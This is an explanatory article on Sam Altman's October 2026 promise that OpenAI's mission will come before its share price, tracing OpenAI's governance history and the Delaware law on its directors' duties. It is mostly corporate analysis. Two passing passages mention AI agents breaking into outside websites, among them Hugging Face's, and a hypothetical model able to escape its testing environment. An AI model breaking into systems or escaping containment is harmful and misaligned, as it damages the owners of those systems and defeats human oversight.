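# Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI's mission will come before its share price

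## What did Altman say about OpenAI's share price?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, he said that OpenAI will put its mission ahead of its share price once its shares trade on a stock exchange, and that the price might fall a lot. The company was still unlisted in early December 2026. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ, and OpenAI gives its own in its Charter.

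Mark Guiducci, Vanity Fair's global editorial director, recorded the conversation in San Francisco on 11 September and a second one on 2 October, and the magazine published them together. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reported the share-price exchange for the technology news site The Next Web, quoting some of Altman's answers and paraphrasing others. Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI, which gives the publisher a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Altman. Such a deal can soften questions more easily than it can change answers, but the questions Dina reports were not especially soft. Guiducci asked whether going public would change the soul of the company, what would happen if the stock fell, and whether Altman does the job for power.

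### What "share price" means for an unlisted company

OpenAI has two main parts. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the business and owns part of it. OpenAI Group is the for-profit company that builds and sells the products. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring, which it calls its recapitalization, that gave the Group ordinary shares and made it a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The public would buy the Group's shares in an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the shares would then trade on an exchange.

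OpenAI has had shareholders for years, and its shares get their price from funding rounds, in which investors buy new shares from the company, and from private sales, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. According to Fortune (2025), a funding round in 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and a sale of shares by current and former employees in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. By June 2026, the New York Times was reporting that an IPO could value the company at $1 trillion.

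Figures like these move in jumps, often months apart, at times the company and a group of investors choose. If OpenAI's prospects worsen between two rounds, the last valuation stands until the next deal. Sellers also need to find a buyer. In the autumn of 2025 Altman told Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital holds OpenAI shares, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer". The head of a listed company cannot make that offer and does not need to. Its shareholders can sell within seconds if they lose faith, and everyone sees the new price, including the employees who own stock and the banks that lend to the firm.

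Up to now, OpenAI has had no public share price that could drop the same afternoon it did something for its mission. Altman was talking about how he and his colleagues would behave under a pressure they have not felt yet, at least not in that form.

### Six claims

Altman's first answer to the question about the company's soul was that OpenAI will not be like other public companies. The rest of what he told Guiducci on the subject comes to six claims:

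- A nonprofit will go on governing OpenAI after the listing. In his words, "we will still have a nonprofit that governs us".
- OpenAI will "remind investors and anyone that thinks about buying our shares" that the mission comes first.
- The mission and strong returns are compatible.
- If the two are ever in tension, the mission wins.
- OpenAI is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.
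- Disappointing profits may drag the stock down, and Altman can live with that: "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know."

Most of what Altman said isn't a promise, and the promises he did make differ a good deal in how much OpenAI would have to give up to keep them.

For now, the claim about the nonprofit describes existing rules. The Foundation controls the Group through special shares that let it appoint the directors, and selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself take those special shares away. After an IPO, the claim depends on what the Foundation, the Group and their regulators choose to leave in place. It will probably hold for the first years. But nonprofit control is only a means of protecting the mission, and it works if the people who run the nonprofit put the mission first even when that is difficult. In his sentence about governance, Altman assumes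 that they will.

Altman's promise to remind investors is a real one, and the easiest of his promises to keep. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus setting out the main risks to buyers, and OpenAI could keep the promise with a paragraph there, which anyone will be able to check. The paragraph would also have some practical value, because a shareholder who bought after reading that OpenAI might sacrifice profit would have a weaker complaint when it did. The warning would let the directors put the mission first but would not require them to.

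Altman presented it as his belief that OpenAI's mission and its returns are compatible. If he is right, OpenAI can nearly always serve humanity and its shareholders with the same decisions, and it will rarely need his promise to put the mission first. But a manager who expects the two goals to coincide will tend to see no conflict in doubtful cases. This is easy to do at OpenAI because building AGI takes enormous sums, and almost any profitable step can be justified as a way of paying for it. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between releasing a lucrative product now and testing it for three more months. An executive could sincerely argue that the early revenue would fund better safety research later, and conclude that releasing the product now serves both the mission and the share price.

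The central claim, that the mission wins any conflict, goes further than a PBC's general duty to balance interests, which lets either side prevail from case to case. Dina paraphrases this sentence, so a qualifier could have been lost. The line Dina does quote, "we are going to put the mission first", has no qualifier and is broadly consistent with the paraphrase. The harder problem is who decides that a conflict exists. In the same September conversation, Altman said that there should be limits to the power of private companies and that the biggest decisions should reflect the will of the people, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. A promise under which OpenAI's own leaders judge what humanity's benefit requires, and whether they have delivered it, is in some tension with those views.

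Altman said OpenAI was ready to accept slower revenue growth, but outsiders would have trouble testing that claim. OpenAI's revenue could be growing quickly yet more slowly than it might have, and no one can look up the revenue a company chose not to earn. The claim becomes testable only when someone can identify a product that OpenAI held back or a customer it turned away, and roughly estimate the money involved.

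### "Then it falls"

Altman's remark about the share price is the most memorable in the interview, but it commits him to the least. Guiducci had asked what happens if the stock falls because OpenAI misses its profit targets. A company can miss its targets for reasons unrelated to its mission, such as a competitor releasing a better model, chips costing more than planned, or customers cancelling. Altman's reply that the price will then fall describes how stock markets work, with some indifference in the tone. The Next Web combined this reply with his promise about the mission, writing in its opening line that OpenAI will put its mission first even if the stock "falls a lot". That is a fair reading of Altman's attitude, given what he had said about tension between mission and returns, but it is a little stronger than his answer to Guiducci's question.

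After making the promise, Altman predicted that the shares would probably be very volatile from quarter to quarter and that patient investors would be happy over time. The second prediction changes the meaning of the promise, because it suggests a mild version in which OpenAI ignores the short-term price for the sake of a higher one later. Plenty of shareholders would agree to that, but under the strong version they would have to accept that their shares may be permanently worth less.

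In one invented case, OpenAI delays a model by six months to finish safety work, and its shares drop by a fifth. Two years later they have more than recovered, so shareholders who held on have lost nothing, and the delay may even have been good business. Altman's remark about patient investors fits this case. In a second invented case, OpenAI permanently gives up a profitable line of products because it has concluded that they do more harm than good, and the shares never regain their old level. Only this case puts the mission above the shareholders' interest. Unless Altman's remark that the mission comes first in any conflict covers cases like this, it describes only ordinary long-term management.

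The main question to ask him is which of the two he meant. My best guess is that he meant both and expects only the mild version to come up.

### What he told Fortune the same day

Altman made his Vanity Fair promise more concrete in another interview on 11 September, an hour with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", which is split between nonprofit and for-profit bodies. He said the company had put up with it for moments like the present one, because it needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives an example of such a decision, reporting that Altman said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed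 to pause or stop AI development.

A pause is a much better test than "the mission" because it has a start date, it costs money that analysts can estimate, and employees would know whether it had happened. It is also narrower. Making sure that AGI benefits everyone presumably also involves who gets access to it, at what price, and who loses work because of it. A company could be scrupulous about pausing dangerous training runs and still decide all of those questions according to what helps its share price. Altman's statements to Fortune were nearly all about safety. On 15 September, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) returned to the interview and again reported him saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. On 5 October, the day the Vanity Fair interviews came out, Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence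 ever be controlled?*, presented his argument as applying to the whole industry, which would have to put safety ahead of speed, competition and a stock market listing.

The timing helps explain Altman's emphasis on the mission. That Tuesday, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. AI agents had recently broken into outside websites, including that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Ma, Altman had told OpenAI's staff a few days earlier that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. It would have been strange for the head of an AI company to say anything else about priorities that Friday. And because the IPO had been put off until 2027 at the earliest, OpenAI had no public shareholders who could object.

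That doesn't make the statements insincere. He said nearly the same thing to two magazines on one day, on camera, in words that any future investor can find, so it is hard to dismiss the promise as a slip. It was also firmer than his position on a listing ten months earlier, in November 2025, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had no date in mind and no board decision, and that he just assumed an IPO was "where things will eventually go".

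Altman discussed the force of non-binding agreements in the second Vanity Fair interview, when Guiducci asked him about an accord on superintelligence that President Donald Trump had signed with AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan reports that Altman said the accord in some sense "has no real power", but that such agreements have social force because people will point to them. Altman's promise in an interview has less force than a signed accord, because he alone made it and he can change his mind or leave his job. But people can point to it too, and shareholders will have the most reason to do so when the share price drops.

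## How has OpenAI ranked mission and profit since 2015?

Since 2015, OpenAI has put its mission ahead of money in its founding certificate, its charter, contracts with its investors and an agreement with two state attorneys general. Most of these documents carried more legal weight than Altman's promise, which he made in an interview, and in some of them OpenAI asked investors to give up more.

### A charity without shareholders

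OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate, copied in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, does not rank mission above profit because nobody could take a profit. The corporation had no stock and was "not organized for the private gain of any person". If it closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to the government.

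The purpose stated in the certificate was looser than today's mission and did not mention AGI. OpenAI was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff, cites OpenAI's articles, as amended in April 2020, for the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. On the 2017 form, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

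American law lets a nonprofit sell things and run a surplus, as long as it does not hand the surplus to owners. OpenAI's early plans were stricter. OpenAI wrote in its application for tax exemption that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. But a charity can change its plans, and OpenAI had a for-profit arm by 2019 and its first product by 2020.

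Altman explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit in a recorded conversation with the investment firm Mosaic Ventures in March 2017. The open letter quotes him as saying that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", and that OpenAI wanted to answer only to humanity as a whole. By September 2026 he had lowered that standard, asking only for room to make some decisions that don't favour shareholders.

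### The Charter's promise to step aside

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Someone who manages another person's affairs, such as a trustee, has a fiduciary duty to act in that person's interest.

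In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. OpenAI made the promise because a late race to AGI might leave no time for safety precautions. This is probably the biggest sacrifice OpenAI has promised to make. It would mean abandoning the race for a technology OpenAI expects to be extraordinarily valuable, which could not be explained as a long-term strategy for raising the share price.

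OpenAI itself decides whether the clause's conditions are met, including whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to AGI. A company that wanted to keep competing could nearly always decide that the rival failed one of them. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and in November 2025 critics were still asking OpenAI to disclose how it would apply the clause.

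It is also unclear how far OpenAI still stands by the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles left it out. Yet the clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter the year before. Altman's own thinking seems to have moved away from the clause, which would have OpenAI help a single leading project finish first. Euronews quotes an April blog post in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring.

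### How the capped-profit company worked

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise something like $10 billion to build AGI. Its cash donations came to about $137 million. In March of that year it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI (2019) gave the arrangement the name "capped-profit". The cap worked like this:

1. Before investing, each investor agreed with OpenAI on a multiple of the sum invested.
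2. The investor could collect returns until they reached that multiple.
3. Everything above it went to the nonprofit.

The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after generating $1 billion. The investor would keep all of the returns if they came to $600 million, but if they came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

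OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the multiples with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". With a multiple of eight, the same $10 million could return at most $80 million, which a successful start-up can return without building AGI.

In a later essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI said the cap removed the incentive to "attempt to capture value without bound" and to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. That reasoning works for investors who have reached their cap, since they gain nothing from taking more risk. But an investor far below a 100-fold cap wants growth as much as any other shareholder, so the highest caps did little to restrain the pursuit of ordinary profits, though they determined who would own an enormous fortune.

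OpenAI announced that it had designed the company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". The company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter, which placed the mission above any duty to make a profit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with big purple boxes to make the terms hard to miss. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

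Altman's 2026 promise to remind investors that the mission comes first is weaker than the agreement each investor had to sign in 2019. Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange signs no such agreement and may never open the prospectus.

The same announcement pledged lasting commitment to the mission but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". This left OpenAI free to change the safeguards around the mission.

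Microsoft invested $1 billion in the summer of 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and technology chief, told Fortune (2019) that licensing was a way to fund the mission, and that OpenAI would not license a technology if doing so went against that mission. Microsoft had no rights to AGI, which the nonprofit would govern. In May 2023, Altman was still presenting the arrangement to the US Senate as a set of safeguards, testifying that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

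### The board dismisses Altman

Six months after that testimony, on 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board did not ask for investors' consent, which the 2019 terms did not require.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. Within five days, Altman was back as chief executive and most of the directors who had voted him out had left the board.

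The episode does not prove that profit beat the mission, though people often cite it as proof. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, and it never publicly identified a decision in which he had chosen money over humanity. Employees may have followed him out of loyalty or dislike of the board's methods, as well as concern for the value of their stakes.

The episode is better evidence about who held power. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and the staff could leave the board in charge of an almost empty company. A board in that position can insist on the mission only if enough employees will stay and work under its decision. The 2019 contracts gave the directors the right to put investors last, but didn't ensure that they would have the people and computers they needed afterwards.

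### The plan to end nonprofit control

Altman had been considering a change of structure since his dismissal, while the cost of running ChatGPT soared, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025). Investors were also pressing for a change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company restructured and let investors hold shares without caps on profits.

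On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published its plan to restructure. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI gave as one reason that the existing rules did not allow its board to "directly consider the interests" of its financial backers.

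That complaint describes the 2019 ranking quite accurately but treats it as a defect. OpenAI had told investors that the mission outranked their returns, and it now found that this made them harder to recruit. The April 2025 open letter argued that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, so the plan's only new freedom was to consider them at the mission's expense. The argument is strong, and OpenAI's published reasons for the plan do not really answer it.

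According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a rich nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much leeway to become a "normal company", whose decisions about prices and safety measures would no longer have to serve the original mission. The open letter argued similarly, by analogy, that a charity devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology would be wrong to sell its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943, however much good it did elsewhere with the money.

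After discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to let the nonprofit keep control of the business, and announced the decision on 5 May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be". He made a similar claim to Vanity Fair the following year, saying that OpenAI won't be like other public companies.

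OpenAI kept its plan to remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He has a point, because competition should keep any one company from making the unlimited profits that the caps were meant to redirect. But if competition holds profits down, a high cap also costs investors nothing, and they would have little reason to want it removed. Low caps of the kind Altman mentioned in 2021 could cost investors a great deal even in a crowded market, so they probably better explain the pressure to remove the caps.

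Ten days later, OpenAI was still contesting the broader legal case against it. In a letter to California's attorney general about a petition from its opponents, OpenAI (2025) argued that the charge of breaching a charitable trust lacked "both factual and legal grounding" and echoed competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. The reversal did not satisfy the critics either, and an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the mission would still play "a much weaker role" than before.

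### What the recapitalization changed

The final terms took shape over the summer. In September, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". This description of the coming rules was narrower than the 2019 promise, which had covered decisions of every kind.

The recapitalization that OpenAI completed that October took the same approach. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, but on everything else they have only a PBC's usual duty to balance interests.

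Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) assesses whether profit still ranks below the mission. Its answer for the new structure is "Yes for safety and security decisions; otherwise no", compared with yes for the 2019 structure and no for the December 2024 plan. The group particularly regretted that the rule putting the mission first does not clearly cover matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission can also conflict. It also regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI and that Microsoft's rights now include AGI technology. Still, the group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal and credited the attorneys general with most of that improvement.

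Altman promises that the mission will come before returns whenever the two conflict. OpenAI's investors agreed to that rule in 2019, but OpenAI then spent a year negotiating a structure in which it applies only to safety and security. His promise therefore also covers prices, access, lobbying and the treatment of workers, where OpenAI's binding rules no longer put the mission first.

The recapitalization also changed the nonprofit's financial stake. The nonprofit had reportedly held about 2% of the old company, plus the right to everything above the caps on returns to investors and employees. If those caps had added up to $500 billion, to use an invented figure, the nonprofit would have been entitled to everything beyond that. It now holds ordinary shares, which were 26% of the total and worth about $130 billion at the time of the recapitalization, and a warrant that gives it more if the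 share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps in detail, so outsiders can't calculate whether the exchange was fair.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion, with nobody at a cap | about $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $5 trillion, with everybody at a cap | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain from the warrant |

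The charity does much better if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but much worse if OpenAI captures the sort of wealth that Altman, soon after OpenAI introduced the profit caps, called "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the new arrangement as a way out of the old conflict, writing that giving the Group the same mission as the Foundation "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". In 2019 OpenAI had drafted its contracts to cover conflicts between the two. A shared mission statement cannot prevent all such conflicts, and the attorneys general evidently did not rely on one, since they insisted on a separate rule for safety.

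### The wording in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax form. OpenAI's description changed several times, and the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, cut it to one sentence. Gioino compared the filings:

| Tax year | Aim | Words on safety | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity | help the world build "safe AI technology" | yes |
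| 2021 | build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | yes |
| 2022–2023 | build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | same as 2021 | yes |
| 2024 | ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | none | no |

Headlines focused on the removal of the word "safely", which had been in the mission statement for only two years, although every earlier version had included "safe". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, read it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He added that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

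Gioino quotes a reply from OpenAI: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." But the company wrote this in December 2024 about a rewording it dates to 2019. The reply explains where the short sentence came from, but not why the words about safety and financial return disappeared from the tax form years later.

The change probably matters less than Ebrahim fears. The new sentence states the mission as the Charter has for years, and OpenAI still writes about safety when it discusses that mission online. A line on a tax form also binds the directors far less than the safety rule in OpenAI Group's certificate, which the attorneys general can cite if the company ignores it.

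The other deletion reveals more about how OpenAI ranks mission and profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, joked that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns". The old phrase had become untrue well before OpenAI removed it, because a company that has taken billions of dollars from investors does need to generate a return. In that sense, the shorter statement is more honest.

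### Musk's lawsuit over the founding promises

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the charity he had funded. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk later sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI before the jury to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

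On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because Musk had missed a three-year deadline (Fortune, 2026).

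OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether it had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer, Molo, correctly told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He was also confident that he would have won on that point, but this is weak evidence because he represented the losing side. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk as saying that he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time there, and even a successful appeal might only reopen the question of the deadline.

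No court has yet decided what the 2015 certificate required of OpenAI. The answer doesn't depend on Musk's motives, though he is an awkward advocate for the mission because he owns a competing AI company.

### Has profit become the end?

OpenAI's critics see this history as a reversal. Not For Private Gain wrote after the recapitalization that it was "saddened to see OpenAI's commercial goals elevated from means to end". It said the nonprofit had launched its commercial subsidiary in 2019 only to pay for its mission. The critics object that OpenAI held itself to a higher standard, benefited from doing so, and then dropped much of that standard under the pressure it had been designed to resist. They do not argue that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

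OpenAI replies that the mission became more expensive. Its estimate of the money it needed rose from about $10 billion in 2019 to hundreds of billions in Altman's letter of May 2025, which said it might eventually need trillions, and investors providing that much want conventional shares. The Charter partly supports this reply, because it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that put its mission first but had no computers would have no influence on how anyone builds AGI.

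The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI has to be the one that builds AGI. If it does, nearly anything that raises money serves the mission. But Brockman said in a 2019 podcast that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and under the Charter the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build it. On that view, OpenAI needs the capital only to the extent that humanity does better with OpenAI in front than with one of its rivals. The critics point out that the strongest argument for preferring OpenAI used to be its duty to put humanity first, and that the restructuring weakened this duty.

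Some evidence suggests that investors did not need OpenAI to give up all of its old ranking of mission above profit. In December 2024 it planned to end nonprofit control, partly to attract them. Five months later it told them the nonprofit would stay in control. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes Altman as saying the compromise worked well enough for investors "that they're happy to continue to fund us". Investors may well have required OpenAI to remove the profit caps, but they did not require it to end the nonprofit's control.

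## What must OpenAI's directors put first by law?

After the recapitalization, the law requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On all other issues, they must balance interests as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

Both standards give the directors more room than they would have in an ordinary Delaware corporation, where they must put stockholders first. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter, write in their 2026 working paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that even there, managers can get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is "modest, subtle, or occasional". In a PBC, they add, the sacrifice can be substantial, obvious and ongoing. If the head of an ordinary listed company said what Altman told Vanity Fair, shareholders could use the remark as evidence in a lawsuit.

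### The rule for safety and security

The safety rule is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the public document that creates a corporation and sets its basic rules. OpenAI included the rule to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted the mission "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", meaning OpenAI Group's financial interests.

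Under Article III, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Because of the words "or any other interest", directors also may not give separate weight to employees whose stock would lose value, to Microsoft as a business partner, or to customers waiting for a new model. They may consider these groups only as part of the humanity that AGI is supposed to benefit.

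The article also provides that a director or officer who complies with the rule, or helps others comply, has not breached a duty to shareholders and is not liable for doing so. If a shareholder lost a lot of money because OpenAI halted a model, it would not help the shareholder to prove that the directors ignored the loss, because the rule required them to ignore it.

Delaware law requires every PBC to balance several interests and makes no exception for safety. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had the board apply the rule "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors". In effect, they treated the balance as already struck, in the mission's favour, for a whole class of decisions. A shareholder could argue that a company cannot settle the balance in advance. That argument would probably fail, because Delaware lets corporations put almost any rule about their directors' powers in the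 certificate as long as it does not contradict state law, but no court has ruled on the question.

The rule controls what directors consider but leaves the decision to them. A board that thinks only of the mission could still release a risky model because it believes the world is safer with OpenAI ahead of its rivals. It could also reason that the revenue would pay for safety research. This treats money as a means to the mission rather than as a benefit to shareholders, and the wording of Article III does not clearly exclude it. A director who was really worried about the share price could make the same argument, and outsiders would have little besides minutes and emails to tell the difference. For this reason, Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require OpenAI to record its reasons for important safety decisions in writing when it makes them.

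### The balance for everything else

Outside safety and security, the directors follow section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, which is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. They must run the company in a way that balances:

- the financial interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of people materially affected by what the corporation does, such as users, workers and neighbours of its data centres;
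- the public benefit named in the certificate, which for OpenAI is the mission.

The legislature did not rank these interests or provide a method for comparing them. As Fried and Reiter point out, directors could give each a third of the weight, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. By the same logic, they could give profit 80%. Delaware's courts have not explained how directors should balance the interests either.

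A court hearing a challenge to a decision will find that the directors met their duty to stockholders and the corporation if they informed themselves before deciding, had no disqualifying personal interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because even a judge who thinks the directors chose badly has to uphold the decision if a sensible person could have supported it.

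Owning stock in a PBC does not give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large holding can therefore usually vote for the more profitable option and still count as disinterested. Under OpenAI's stricter 2019 terms, directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

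OpenAI Group's certificate shields directors who fail the test from paying damages, and under section 365 a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless there was a conflict of interest. A successful plaintiff might get a court to block or undo the decision, but would not normally collect money from the directors. Fried and Reiter note that this makes suing less attractive even to someone who is sure the board got the balance wrong.

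Most of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where they must further the mission and owe nothing to the Group's investors as such. OpenAI arranged the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, these directors take yearly training meant to teach them that they owe their duties to the mission rather than "to private or other interests". That is true of their work for the Foundation, but on the Group's board the law requires them to weigh shareholders' private interests in most of what they do. The same director must therefore weigh different interests when deciding the Group's subscription prices than when deciding the Foundation's priorities.

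### Two decisions that cost shareholders $100 billion

To see how the two standards apply, suppose OpenAI is listed and worth $1.25 trillion. Its board makes a decision for the sake of the mission, and the shares fall 8%, losing $100 billion in market value.

In one version, tests show that a new model can break out of its testing environment, and the board holds it back for a year while engineers work on the problem. In the other, the board raises prices more slowly than it could and keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers about health and money. Nobody claims that the advertisements would be dangerous, but the board thinks people everywhere should have access to advice that nobody has paid to influence.

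| | Halting the model | Turning down advertising |
|---|---|---|
| May the directors weigh the shareholders' loss? | No | Yes, and they have to |
| May they accept the loss for the mission? | Yes | Yes |
| May they protect the share price instead? | No | Yes |
| What would Altman's promise require? | Putting the mission first | Putting the mission first |

Altman's promise adds nothing to the directors' existing legal duty when the board halts the model. They would violate Article III if they released it to spare shareholders the $100 billion loss.

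In the advertising decision, keeping his promise would cost shareholders money that the law does not require them to give up. If the directors took the advertisers' money and recorded that they had considered users and the mission, they would almost certainly win in court. They would be almost as safe if they refused it. A shareholder suing over the lost $100 billion would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would give up that much to protect users' trust. None of this would be easy to show about a company whose certificate names a benefit to all of humanity as its purpose.

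The law probably permits what Altman promised. But Section 365 requires directors to balance interests, and a board that announced in advance that the mission would always come first might seem to have stopped balancing. To avoid this, a careful board would consider the shareholders' loss in each case and write down why the mission outweighed it before deciding. It could keep Altman's promise this way for years, though a later board could drop the promise without amending the certificate.

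### Where "safety and security" ends

Advertising in ChatGPT is fairly easy to classify if nobody thinks it is dangerous. Many other decisions are harder, and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a September update on the restructuring that OpenAI has not publicly described how it classifies them. The group wants OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language.

The California memorandum partly defines safety and security issues, saying they include everything decided by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that can halt the release of a model. A question therefore becomes a safety issue once the committee takes it up, and the Group's directors then have to leave profit out of it. If nobody brings the question to the committee, executives can more easily treat it as ordinary business. This gives whoever sets the committee's agenda some say over which legal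 standard applies.

Fried and Reiter expect the safety rule to apply widely. They argue that because safety issues are "embedded in many AI projects", directors will often be free, or even obliged, to disregard profit. They are probably right that directors will be free to do so, since a board that wants to put the mission first can find a safety aspect in almost anything OpenAI does and rely on Article III for protection. But the wording is vague enough that a board that wants the revenue can describe the same project as commercial, so the rule is a poor way to hold reluctant directors to the mission.

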